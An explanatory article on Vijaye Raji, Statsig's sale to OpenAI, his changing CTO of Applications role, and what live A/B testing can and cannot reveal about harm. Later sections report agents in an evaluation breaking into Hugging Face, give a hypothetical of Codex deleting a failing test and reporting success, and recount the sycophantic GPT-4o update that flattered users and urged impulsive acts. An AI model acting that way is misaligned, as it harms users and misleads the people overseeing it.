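# Vijaye Raji, Statsig and the job of CTO of Applications at OpenAI

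## Who is Vijaye Raji, and what does Statsig do?

Vijaye Raji is a software engineer and executive who founded Statsig, a company near Seattle. Statsig makes an experimentation platform, which is software that other companies use to test changes to their products on live users. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig, and as part of the deal Raji became chief technology officer of Applications, the organisation within OpenAI that turns research into products. Before Statsig he spent about nine years at Microsoft and ten at Facebook (now Meta).

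OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company. Its best-known product is ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and does tasks described in ordinary language. Codex, its AI agent for writing software, now has users well beyond programmers. Raji said in Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (October 2026) that the company's products reach more than 1.2 billion people a week. A change that annoys one in a thousand of those users therefore annoys over a million people.

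### From Microsoft to Facebook

Raji joined Microsoft after working for Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company that sent him to Finland to work for Nokia. Boutin's profile *Vijaye Raji Wants You to Think Impact* lists his Microsoft projects, including the Windows Application Framework and the programming environment Visual Studio. The profile appears on the website of Sequoia Capital, a Statsig investor.

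He also created Small Basic, a programming language for beginners, as a side project. Others at Microsoft helped, but Price (2016), in *Interviews with Vijaye Raji, the creator of Small Basic*, credits Raji with the core design and code. In the launch post on a Microsoft developer blog (2008), Raji explained that he had asked colleagues how they learned to program. Most had started with some version of BASIC, a simple language from the 1960s. When he asked how they would teach their own children, they had no good answer, because the modern versions had grown powerful and daunting. So Small Basic has no more than 15 keywords and leaves out most features of professional languages.

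Raji joined Facebook in early 2011. In a November 2015 interview, GeekWire's *Facebook's big Seattle engineering office prepares for even more growth*, he recalled counting five engineers at twelve desks when he first visited the Seattle office. By then the office had more than 500 engineers, and Raji was one of its leaders. His team had built Facebook's ads for installing mobile apps. He later worked on Facebook Marketplace and, according to his biography on the Statsig blog, rose to vice president, running first gaming and then entertainment. He led the Seattle office for five years. Facebook's staff in the region numbered 5,000 according to *3 Seattle Facebook Engineers Discuss Their Work on Messenger, Marketplace and Groups* (Dol, 2019), and 6,500 by the end of Raji's time there according to Boutin.

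At Facebook, the speed struck Raji most. He had come from the Windows team, where a release could take three years. In a January 2012 interview for Facebook's engineering blog, he described having an idea in the morning and seeing more than 800 million people use the result by evening. But in 2023, on *Statsig Founder Vijaye Raji on Product Building, Launching a Startup, and AI*, a podcast by Madrona, another of Statsig's investors, he said that his first releases had been "a little scary". He said he had expected something to break all the time, and came to trust the process only after he understood the tools underneath it.

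### From Facebook's tools to a company

Raji described those tools in a post on the Statsig blog in spring 2021, when the company was new. He wrote that almost every Facebook engineer used three of them daily.

- **Gatekeeper** controlled who could see a feature. Engineers could show it to testers, then to a small group of the public, then to everyone, and switch it off at once if something went wrong. It also had duller uses, such as limiting a feature to English speakers until the translations were ready.
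- **Quick Experiments** ran A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a product and compare what they do.
- **Deltoid** showed how each new feature affected the measurements that the whole company cared about, so that an engineer could spot damage in some part of the product that nobody had been thinking about.

Companies the size of Uber or Spotify could build such tools themselves, but most companies could not, and Raji saw a business in selling them. According to Boutin, Raji had settled on the idea by early 2019, but Mark Zuckerberg offered him the entertainment job and he stayed for nearly two more years. He left in February 2021 and took seven colleagues with him. GeekWire's *Former Facebook exec Vijaye Raji leads new startup Statsig* reported that a test version of Statsig was open to developers by the end of March.

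Raji told Madrona that for about eight months Statsig could not persuade people to use its product even for free. Then a burst of data arrived from Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, which the team at first took for an attack on its servers. It came from a former Facebook engineer who had started using Statsig. The team went looking for other people who had left Facebook and missed its tools, and Raji remembered the meditation app Headspace as the first customer. His account may be slightly simplified, since the company's August 2021 announcement already named three other customers.

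In that announcement, Statsig said it had raised $10.4 million in its first large funding round. Sequoia led the round, and Madrona and several individuals took part, including Fidji Simo, a former Facebook executive who would later be Raji's boss at OpenAI. In April 2022, Statsig (2022) announced a further round of $43 million, also led by Sequoia, and named customers such as Notion, Brex and Headspace. The company had 31 employees at the time.

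Statsig raised $100 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion in May 2025, in its last funding round before the OpenAI deal. ICONIQ Growth led the round. Weiss and Garfinkle (2025), in *Statsig raises $100 million at $1.1 billion valuation*, reported that $80 million went to the company for new shares and $20 million went to employees who sold some of theirs. Statsig then had about $40 million in annualised revenue and 140 staff, and would not say whether it made a profit. OpenAI was already a customer.

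### How a test runs

To see how the parts of the platform fit together, suppose the makers of a messaging app have redesigned its home screen and want to know whether the new design brings more people back the next day.

They start with a feature flag, which Statsig calls a "feature gate". This is a switch that turns a feature on or off for chosen users without a new software release. The app contains both home screens, and the flag determines which one each user sees.

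Statsig then assigns users at random, without keeping a list of who is in which group. Statsig's *How Evaluation Works* describes the method. The software joins the user's ID to a "salt", a string unique to that rule, and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. It divides that number by 10,000 and uses the remainder to place the user in one of 10,000 buckets. For a 50% split, half of the buckets get the new screen. Because the same ID and salt always produce the same number, each person sees the same screen on every visit. Another experiment uses a different salt, which reshuffles the users, so the people who get the new version in one test don't all end up in the same group in the next.

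When the app checks which screen to show, Statsig also records which version of the experiment the user gets. The app separately logs what people do, including whether they open it the next day. Joining the two records gives a return rate for each group.

Say that each group has 100,000 users. Of those with the old screen, 40.0% return the next day, and of those with the new one, 40.6%. The difference is 0.6 percentage points. Two random groups would differ a little even if the screens were identical, so the platform has to work out how large a gap chance alone tends to produce. The usual measure is the standard error:

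√(0.400 × 0.600 / 100,000 + 0.406 × 0.594 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference, here from roughly 0.17 to 1.03 points. If the team ran the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. Because this interval is entirely above zero, statisticians would call the result statistically significant, the phrase that Statsig's name abbreviates. With only 10,000 users in each group, the interval for the same 0.6-point difference would widen to about −0.76 to 1.96, and the team could not tell a gain from a loss.

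The result is good evidence that the new screen caused more people to return. Who saw it was random, so the two groups should be similar in age, country and habits. The best estimate is 600 extra returning users per 100,000, though 200 or 1,000 would also fit the data.

The test does not show why people came back, though. Perhaps they liked the screen, or they could not find a message and had to try again. A next-day figure also cannot show whether the gain lasts a month. It is an average, which can hide a group for whom things got worse. Raji told Madrona, for example, that a new registration feature might raise sign-ups by 4% overall but lower them by 20% on Android phones in non-English-speaking countries. A return rate is also a poor measure of harm, since people may come back to something that is bad for them.

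### Guardrails and staged rollouts

For these reasons, a careful team watches more than one metric. A guardrail metric is one that must not get worse in an experiment, even if the main metric improves. In the invented example, it might be the share of users whose app crashes. If that share rose from 0.50% to 0.60%, the interval for the increase would run from about 0.04 to 0.16 percentage points. The increase in crashes would be as real as the increase in visits, so a team using crashes as a guardrail would hold back the new screen.

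Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* reports that the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics show a decline. Spotify sells testing software too, so it has a reason to advertise the number. Still, the figure suggests that engineers often damage something they did not mean to touch, and that they find out only by measuring it.

Choosing the metrics takes judgement. Statsig advises its customers that a team with too few metrics misses problems and a team with too many slows itself down. A team that checks twenty unrelated metrics at the 95% level should also expect about one false alarm even when the change does nothing. Because metrics can move in conflicting directions, Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* recommends writing down an explicit decision rule and designing the experiment around it. The software can calculate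 all the intervals, but somebody still has to decide how many more crashes to accept in exchange for more visits.

If the numbers look acceptable, the team moves to a staged rollout. It releases the change to a small share of users first and then widens it, say from 1% to 10%, then 50%, then everyone. Datadog's *Traffic splitting*, part of the manual for a competing product, explains that when a company raises a rollout from 30% to 50%, the people who already had the feature keep it, because of the buckets. On Statsig, a team that sees trouble at 50% can set the flag to zero, fix the fault and return to 50%. The same half of the users will get the feature again if the team reuses the same rule. Some companies also keep a "holdout", a group of users who stay on the default version while everyone else gets the changes.

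### Raji's view of product building

OpenAI wrote in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) that Statsig was founded on a belief in rapid experiments, tight feedback loops and decisions informed by data. Raji had been saying much the same for a decade. In the 2015 GeekWire interview, he defended Facebook's motto "move fast and break things", which to him meant that "making stuff work is far more important than talking about it".

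He argues for this by pointing out how often product builders are wrong. He told Madrona that Facebook had learned that, unless you are Steve Jobs, about a third of your product ideas help, a third make no difference and the rest do damage. These are round numbers from memory, and he gave no data for them. But if they are roughly right, a company can improve its product by finding the harmful third and switching it off, and discussion alone won't reliably identify it. Raji also thought the tools changed how people behaved. He said engineers at Facebook who saw bad numbers cut their own features without taking it personally.

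He did not think data should decide everything. "Data is always optimizing locally," he told Boutin. A team that follows every small improvement can miss a larger one, which may require accepting worse numbers for a while. He said it takes courage to see where the data is heading and go the other way.

In the same profile, however, he described testing more simply: "If the customers like it, the numbers go up." This is the weakest step in his case, because the numbers measure what people do, and people use things more for many reasons besides liking them. Boutin's own example of a Facebook engineer's achievement is a feature that raised engagement by 2.5%.

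By 2023 Raji was applying the same approach to AI. He told Madrona that some of the biggest AI companies used Statsig to check whether a new model, a reworded prompt or a changed setting made their product better or worse. Developers could test a model on stored data before release, he said, but only live use showed how the change affected the business. OpenAI used Statsig this way while it was still a customer. In testimonials on Statsig's website, OpenAI's head of data engineering, Paul Ellwood, writes of hundreds of experiments across hundreds of millions of users, and Andy Glover, an OpenAI engineer, says the software lets the company "turn every release into an A/B test".

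## What did OpenAI buy, and what has Raji been in charge of?

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would buy Statsig, whose software it was already using to test its own products, and that Raji would become CTO of Applications. Business Standard puts the price at about $1.1 billion in OpenAI stock. Investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion earlier that year, according to GeekWire, so the price was roughly 0.4% of that valuation.

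Investors had also valued Statsig at $1.1 billion in its May funding round, so OpenAI seems to have paid little or no premium. The price was still more than 27 times Statsig's annualised revenue. Because OpenAI paid in stock, the value of what the sellers received depends on how OpenAI does.

### The terms

OpenAI wrote that Statsig's employees would become OpenAI employees once the deal closed. Statsig would "continue operating independently" and keep serving customers from its Seattle-area office, and OpenAI would take its time with any integration. The deal needed regulatory approval.

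GeekWire reported that Statsig had 155 employees and planned to have nearly 200 by early 2026. More than 100 of the 155 worked in the Seattle area, where OpenAI had about 169 people of its own, so the deal greatly enlarged OpenAI's presence there.

OpenAI does not seem to have announced when the deal closed. It must have closed by early May 2026, because the Statsig team was working at OpenAI by then. That month the head of a rival company spoke of "seven months after purchasing Statsig", which suggests the deal closed in October 2025, but he may have been counting loosely from the announcement.

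Neowin's *OpenAI acquires Statsig, introduces new leadership changes* argued that OpenAI's real aim in buying Statsig was to hire Raji. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) expected people to see the deal as a way of hiring talent, but thought the testing software would also be useful, given OpenAI's growing ambitions in consumer products. If OpenAI wanted only the staff, it paid about $7 million per employee.

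The deal put some of Statsig's customers in the awkward position of getting their testing software from a competitor. Neowin named Microsoft, Atlassian and Notion among Statsig's customers, and Microsoft, at least, sells AI assistants that compete with ChatGPT. A supplier of testing software may learn which unreleased features its customers are trying, who is getting them and whether they work. That risk was probably smaller for customers who used Statsig's "warehouse-native" version, which runs the analysis inside the customer's own data store. None of the competing customers seems to have said publicly what it thought of the sale, and it is not clear whether any left because of it.

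### What OpenAI kept and what it passed on

The plan to keep Statsig independent ended about eight months after the announcement. On 5 May 2026 Amplitude, a Californian analytics software company that had competed with Statsig, announced that it would take on Statsig's brand and customers. Its chief executive, Spenser Skates, wrote in *Amplitude and Statsig Partnership* that Amplitude would maintain and develop the platform, with help from "the Statsig team at OpenAI" during the transition.

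Amplitude described the deal as a partnership, not an acquisition, MarketBeat reported. But Amplitude's finance chief, Andrew Casey, told investors at an event covered by Barchart that the company accounted for it as a purchase of assets. That treatment fits the deal, because Amplitude got the customers, the brand and the use of the technology, while the people who had built the technology stayed at OpenAI.

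The business that Amplitude took over looks surprisingly small. When the sale to OpenAI was announced, Statsig said it had "thousands" of customers besides the well-known ones. Casey counted 320, and Amplitude expected them to bring in about $16 million a year in recurring revenue, compared with the roughly $40 million Statsig had reported a year earlier. The expected figure is $17 million in LSEG's transcript of Amplitude's second-quarter call.

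Part of the gap comes from how the two companies count. Casey said Amplitude leaves out certain monthly contracts, contracts with less than six months to run, contracts that customers can cancel at will, and customers it expects to lose. OpenAI's own payments to Statsig presumably dropped out as well, and the thousands of customers probably included companies on the free plan. Some customers may also have left after the sale, but the published figures don't show how many.

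In *Statsig + Amplitude* (2026), Amplitude vice president Chris Yu described the first six weeks of the handover. Yu was leading about 50 Amplitude employees who kept the platform running and supported its customers. The original team had taken them through the code, operations and planned features, and had found documentation that was years old. Customers told Yu that they liked what they had and did not want to lose it. Amplitude planned to connect the data in the two products by the end of September, and Yu promised further investment in Statsig's statistics software. On the earnings call the day after the May announcement, Casey had also said that Amplitude would hire more people to work on Statsig (LSEG transcript, *Q1 2026 Amplitude Inc Earnings Call*, 2026).

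Alex Atzberger, chief executive of Optimizely, which also sells testing software, was much less hopeful. In MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers*, he said Amplitude was getting "a race car without a driver". He predicted that innovation would slow, support would suffer, and Amplitude would eventually shut down either Statsig or its own overlapping product.

Atzberger has an interest in winning those customers, but his point about the staff was fair, because 50 people new to the software had taken over from a company of 155. The shutdown he predicted had not happened by November 2026. On 10 November, a software directory's page, *Statsig Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, still listed Statsig for sale under its own name, with a free plan and a paid one from $150 a month.

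The original team is still called Statsig inside OpenAI. OpenAI's job advertisement for the team, *Senior Software Engineer, Product*, describes it as responsible for the company's core systems for experiments, rollouts and analytics. Other teams use these systems to launch features and to see how changes to products and models perform in real use. Casey also said that OpenAI uses Statsig to learn how people interact with ChatGPT.

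OpenAI ended up with Raji, his engineers and its own testing system, and it gave up selling that system to others. This mostly supports the view that the deal was a way of hiring, but the software still matters, since OpenAI continues to assign a team to it.

### The job that Raji was hired to do

OpenAI announced that Raji would "head product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex". He would also be responsible for infrastructure and Integrity, the industry's name for teams that detect and limit abuse of a product. He would report to Fidji Simo, then CEO of Applications.

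Product engineering means turning a model into something people can use. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the app sends it to OpenAI's servers, which check the user's account and limits, pass the question and the earlier conversation to a model, then return the answer and save it. Product engineers build nearly everything in this process except the model.

The announcement did not put Raji in charge of the researchers who train OpenAI's models. Hinchliffe (2026) reports in *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* that Sam Altman, the chief executive, handled research and computing power, while Simo ran nearly all of the business and oversaw more than half of the staff. Raji worked on Simo's side, with a lot of control over how the models reached the public but no formal authority over how the company trained them.

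His title is easy to misread because OpenAI has had several CTOs at once. Business Standard's headline calls him simply "CTO". Srinivas Narayanan was CTO of B2B, or business products, until he left in 2026. In July 2026 Uday Ruddarraju announced that he was now CTO, Compute, as Kulkarni (2026) reported in *Uday Ruddarraju Appointed CTO, Compute At Microsoft-Backed OpenAI*. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run models. In October, *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI “to build something new”* (Kumar, 2026) reported that Ruddarraju would take over the whole compute organisation from Katti. Raji's responsibility for infrastructure is separate from that organisation.

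### How the job changed in 2026

By the spring of 2026 Simo had a new title, CEO of AGI deployment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. On 3 April she told employees that she was taking several weeks of medical leave. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, would run the product organisation while she was away, and three other executives would divide up the business side, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*. Axios did not mention Raji, but he worked on products, so he presumably reported to Brockman during her leave.

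The larger change came on 15 May. The Verge's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* reported on a memo in which Brockman, now officially in charge of all products, explained that OpenAI would concentrate on agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks and do not just answer questions. It would merge ChatGPT and Codex into one product. AIChief's *OpenAI Reshuffles Leaders to Conquer AI Agent Race*, a summary of The Verge's report, gives the four areas under Brockman and their leaders:

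- **Core product and platform:** Thibault Sottiaux, who had led engineering for Codex.
- **Critical enterprise industries:** Nick Turley, who had run ChatGPT.
- **Consumer areas such as health, commerce and personal finance:** Ashley Alexander, who had been vice president of healthcare products.
- **Core infrastructure, ads, data science and growth:** Raji.

Sottiaux's area covered products for consumers, businesses and developers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. So he appears to have taken over the engineering of ChatGPT and Codex, which was the first item in Raji's original job description.

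In one sense the change looks like a demotion, since Raji no longer led the engineering of the company's two best-known products. But the new areas suit his background. His team at Facebook had built a successful kind of advertising, and he had then founded a company that sold tools to data scientists and growth teams, which work on getting more people to sign up for a product and keep using it. Advertising was also important to OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and was under pressure to make money. The published accounts give no reason for the choice of Raji.

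The new arrangement also put the people who want a product to grow under the same executive as the data scientists who measure its effects. That should make it quicker to run experiments and act on the results. It could also make it harder for data scientists to argue against changes that increase growth, though there is no public evidence of how this has worked at OpenAI.

It is unclear whether Raji's new job includes Integrity, which was in the 2025 announcement but is not in the May 2026 list. He may have kept it as part of core infrastructure, or it may have gone to someone else.

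It is also unclear what "core infrastructure" covers. The name suggests the shared software systems that all of the products depend on, but the reports of the memo do not define it. It evidently excludes the data centres, because The Next Web reported that Brockman kept responsibility for AI infrastructure, including Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme.

In May OpenAI still said it expected Simo to come back. On 9 July she announced that she would not return and would become a part-time adviser. Hinchliffe reported that Brockman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, would divide much of her work, and that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, would take some of it. Ten months after OpenAI announced his hiring, Raji had lost the boss who brought him in.

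More executives left in August, including Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Brockman was getting involved at every level of the company. In The Verge's August podcast *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, the reporter Hayden Field said that Brockman now controlled all four arms of the company, and she still listed core infrastructure, ads, data science and growth together. Raji was not among the seven departures named in the podcast.

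He was still CTO of Applications in mid-October, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced any change to his job since.

### The job as Raji described it in October 2026

Raji visited Bengaluru in October 2026 for DevDay Exchange, an OpenAI event for software developers. In an interview there with Business Standard, he talked about much more than the four areas he was given in May. He may have been speaking for the whole company, as executives on tour usually do, or his job may extend beyond those areas.

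Raji said OpenAI's products had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. In August, OpenAI (2026) had put the number at more than one billion. Both figures are minimums, so the difference does not show exactly how fast the company was growing. Raji also said that twice as many people in India were using ChatGPT as a year earlier.

OpenAI was considering a separate version of its products for India. Raji said that Indians often use ChatGPT by voice and mix Hindi and English in one conversation. Most have Android phones, while Americans tend to have iPhones, and many have unreliable connections. OpenAI was therefore working on voice, native Android apps and keeping the service usable when the connection drops. It was adding 13 new voices in seven languages, including two in Hindi, and planned to extend voice to India's other major languages, starting with the most widely spoken. The pace would depend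 on finding enough training data.

He was also using the trip to review about 30 products that OpenAI had announced at its main DevDay event and ask which mattered for India. He mentioned the streaming service JioHotstar as an example of what Indian companies were already building. Cricket fans can ask its voice assistant about particular overs in a match.

Raji said that nearly everyone at OpenAI, including the finance and legal teams, had come to use Codex since February, and that token usage had grown 17-fold in twelve months. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so this measures how much work people give the software, but not how much of that work was useful.

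Raji also cited large productivity gains inside the company, measured partly by the number of pull requests, which are code changes that an engineer submits for others to review. That number is closer to a measure of output, but it is still imperfect, because an engineer with an AI agent can easily submit more changes, some of which may be small or need fixing later. Raji's former company, Statsig, sold software for finding out which changes help, and results of that kind would have been more convincing.

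Raji defended advertising as a way to make AI affordable, saying it can help pay for the free version of ChatGPT and so bring it to more people. OpenAI also sells a cheap subscription called Go, which it launched in India before other countries. His argument for ads is reasonable, since every free conversation uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. But Raji has been in charge of both ads and growth since May, and ads generally earn more when people come back more often. This gives OpenAI a financial reason to increase use of the free version, whether or not the extra use is good for users.

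## What has Raji said about safety, and what can live testing show about it?

A search turns up only a few public remarks by Raji on safety. In OpenAI's announcement of his appointment in September 2025, he said he believed in making AI that is "reliable, and truly beneficial to people everywhere". In October 2026 he told Business Standard that OpenAI had invested heavily in safety and in alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people actually want, including when nobody is checking.

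In the same interview he discussed privacy and said that OpenAI itself guarantees how it treats the data people share with it. Businesses that build on its models can have "zero data retention", which means that OpenAI does not store their requests or the model's answers. A private cloud service, which OpenAI had announced at DevDay, would also keep the model's processing of each request private. These measures protect customers, but they may reduce safety, since a company that stores nothing has less to look at when it investigates abuse.

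When asked about entry-level jobs, Raji compared AI with the technologies that transformed banking. He thought it could change jobs and skills, raise the level of the work people do and create new jobs. He also said that AI lets smaller teams build products, and that OpenAI had not studied its effect on India's IT services industry, which includes his former employer, Wipro. He may be right to be optimistic, but smaller teams could mean more companies or fewer workers, and he had no study to show which.

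In his March 2026 appearances, Raji spoke mostly about work. At a Seattle event on 24 March, covered in GeekWire's *Everyone is a builder*, he argued that AI models can already do far more than people ask of them, and that people need to adapt. In GeekWire's *On location at OpenAI in Bellevue with CTO of Applications Vijaye Raji*, he estimated that teams using Codex produced two to three times as much code. GeekWire's written accounts of both conversations do not mention safety.

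The search found no comment by Raji on the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents misbehaved. In July, for example, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR described the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Raji may have commented in a recording or behind a paywall, or perhaps nobody asked him.

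Other executives usually speak for OpenAI on these subjects. Altman admitted to "some missteps" in an August interview with TIME, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). Brockman discussed alignment in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), chief scientist Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

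### Who handles safety at OpenAI

Integrity, which OpenAI made one of Raji's responsibilities in 2025, deals mainly with people who misuse the products. Some Integrity staff investigate new kinds of abuse so that other teams can write policies and build defences against them, according to OpenAI's job advertisement *Protection Scientist Engineer, Integrity*. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Integrity Foundations* describes Integrity as part of a larger group that defends against financial abuse and large-scale attacks.

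Suppose a fraudster opens an account to advertise a fake investment on ChatGPT. Going by OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Ads Integrity*, the team's systems would try to verify the business, look for warning signs in the account's behavior and check the ad, using fixed rules, machine-learning models and human reviewers together. Many of these decisions have to happen almost instantly, and a system that is too strict will block honest advertisers.

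The job advertisements do not name the head of Integrity, so they do not show whether Raji still runs it. Since he is in charge of ads, his engineers presumably work with the Ads Integrity team either way.

Alignment research is about how the model itself behaves. Pachocki, quoted by ThePrint, says the goal is to get AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, whether or not it believes people are supervising it. If an honest programmer asks Codex to fix a failing test, and it deletes the test and reports success, that is an alignment problem. Catching a criminal who uses Codex to write malicious software is Integrity's job, though a well-aligned model would also refuse to help the criminal.

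OpenAI has a separate group called Safety Systems. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* lists the group's work as evaluations, safeguards, release decisions and red teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group's head, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would temporarily replace him. It also reported that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. They are therefore grouped with the researchers, outside the areas that Brockman gave Raji.

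The board's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the four-member committee. Kolter said it could ask OpenAI to delay a model until the company took certain precautions, and that its concerns included the effects of chatbots on mental health. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made his oversight part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure as a business.

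Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, so it is very hard for outsiders to judge how much its power to do so matters. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, thought the commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, but could also have no effect in practice.

In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot that let outsiders examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

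### How live testing can limit harm

OpenAI presents live testing partly as a safety tool. Another of its job advertisements, *Product Manager, Statsig*, lists "rollout safety" among the Statsig team's responsibilities.

Releasing a change to a small share of users first limits the harm it can do. Suppose a change would harm one user in 1,000. If OpenAI released it to 1.2 billion people at once, it would harm 1.2 million of them. If OpenAI started with 1% of users, it would harm 12,000, which is still a lot of people, but the team could then use a feature flag to switch the change off before it reached everyone else.

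The team has to notice the harm first, and an A/B test can help with this too. If complaints rise only in the group with the new feature, the feature is probably the cause. If they rise in both groups, the cause may be something else, such as a news story.

Companies also can't predict everything. Simo told Wired in 2025 that new behaviour appeared every week with the features OpenAI launched, and that some of it posed new safety problems (Paoli, 2025, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products*). If that is right, some problems will only show up in real use, and it is better to find them while a feature has few users and can be switched off.

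Live testing works best for harm that is fairly common, appears quickly and stops when the feature is switched off, such as crashes. It works less well for leaks of private data, because switching off the feature does not bring the data back.

Some harm also happens before any customer sees the product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's precautions into those for research, internal use and public release. A/B tests on customers belong to public release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was evaluating them, so no customer test could have prevented the break-in.

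### Why rare harm is hard to see

A company might give a new chatbot model to 100,000 users and keep another 100,000 on the old one. If 10 people using the old model and 15 using the new one came to serious harm during the test, the observed rate would be 50% higher with the new model.

For rare events, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the total number of cases:

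√(10 + 15) = 5

The difference is also 5, so the 95% interval runs from about −4.8 to 14.8 cases per 100,000 users. The result is consistent with the new model more than doubling the harm, cutting it by nearly half or having no effect. But if the increase is real and the company releases the model to 1.2 billion people, the model will harm 60,000 more of them.

A team that reads "no significant increase" as "no increase" would release the model. A safer rule is to release it only if the interval rules out an increase above some limit, say 2 cases per 100,000. The model in the example would fail, because the interval extends to 14.8. This rule requires evidence that the new version is acceptable, rather than just a lack of evidence that it is harmful. It also requires larger and slower tests.

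OpenAI can run much larger tests than most companies. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 95% confidence level, it would need about 780,000 users in each group, which is well under 1% of its users. It therefore can't reasonably cite a lack of users as a reason not to test for harm of this kind. The test itself would harm about 40 extra people.

If a harm a thousand times rarer rose from 1 to 1.5 cases per 10 million users, the company would need about 780 million people in each group to detect the increase. The two groups would total nearly 1.6 billion people, more than the 1.2 billion weekly users that Raji cited.

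All of this assumes that someone can count the cases. Software records crashes automatically, but nothing does the same when a man stops taking his medication because a chatbot encouraged him. The company could use another AI model to look for warning signs in conversations. If that model caught every real case but also wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, each group would have about 100 false alarms. The counts would become 110 and 115, and the standard error would rise from 5 to 15. The company would then need nine times as many users to detect the same increase as reliably.

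The rates in the example are plausible. Paoli reported that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent each week, when the product had about 800 million weekly users. That is at least 25 in every 100,000. Many may have been ill already, and a count cannot show whether ChatGPT made them worse. A randomised comparison could show this if it measured the right things for long enough, but some harm may take months to develop, and a typical product test ends sooner.

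### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that did well in A/B tests but turned out to be harmful. The release came more than four months before the company announced Raji's appointment, and OpenAI did not name the software that ran the tests.

The update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

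OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which generally looked good, and a small A/B test, in which users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's measurements in such tests usually include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It had trained the model partly on users' approval and was now testing it partly on the same thing, so a model that had learned to flatter users would be expected to pass.

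Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had indicated that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company chose to rely on the good numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

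The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. There may have been other causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message (standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) that had unintended effects.

The release was also too fast for a staged rollout to give much protection. It began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday, but OpenAI did not clearly see that something was wrong until Sunday. That night it changed the system message, and on Monday it began to restore the old model, which took about 24 hours. If OpenAI had limited the release to 1% of users for those first few days, it might have found the same problem while exposing far fewer people.

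Still, live use revealed in days what the tests had missed, and OpenAI was able to undo the change. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and they did. The mistake was to treat this as evidence that the model was good for them.

Raji's old view, that the numbers go up when customers like something, favors releasing the update. But he also told Boutin, "You need to have product sense and apply it to the data", and the expert testers were using something very like product sense.

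OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests and consider an extra trial phase for volunteers. It also said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. Most importantly, it committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly.
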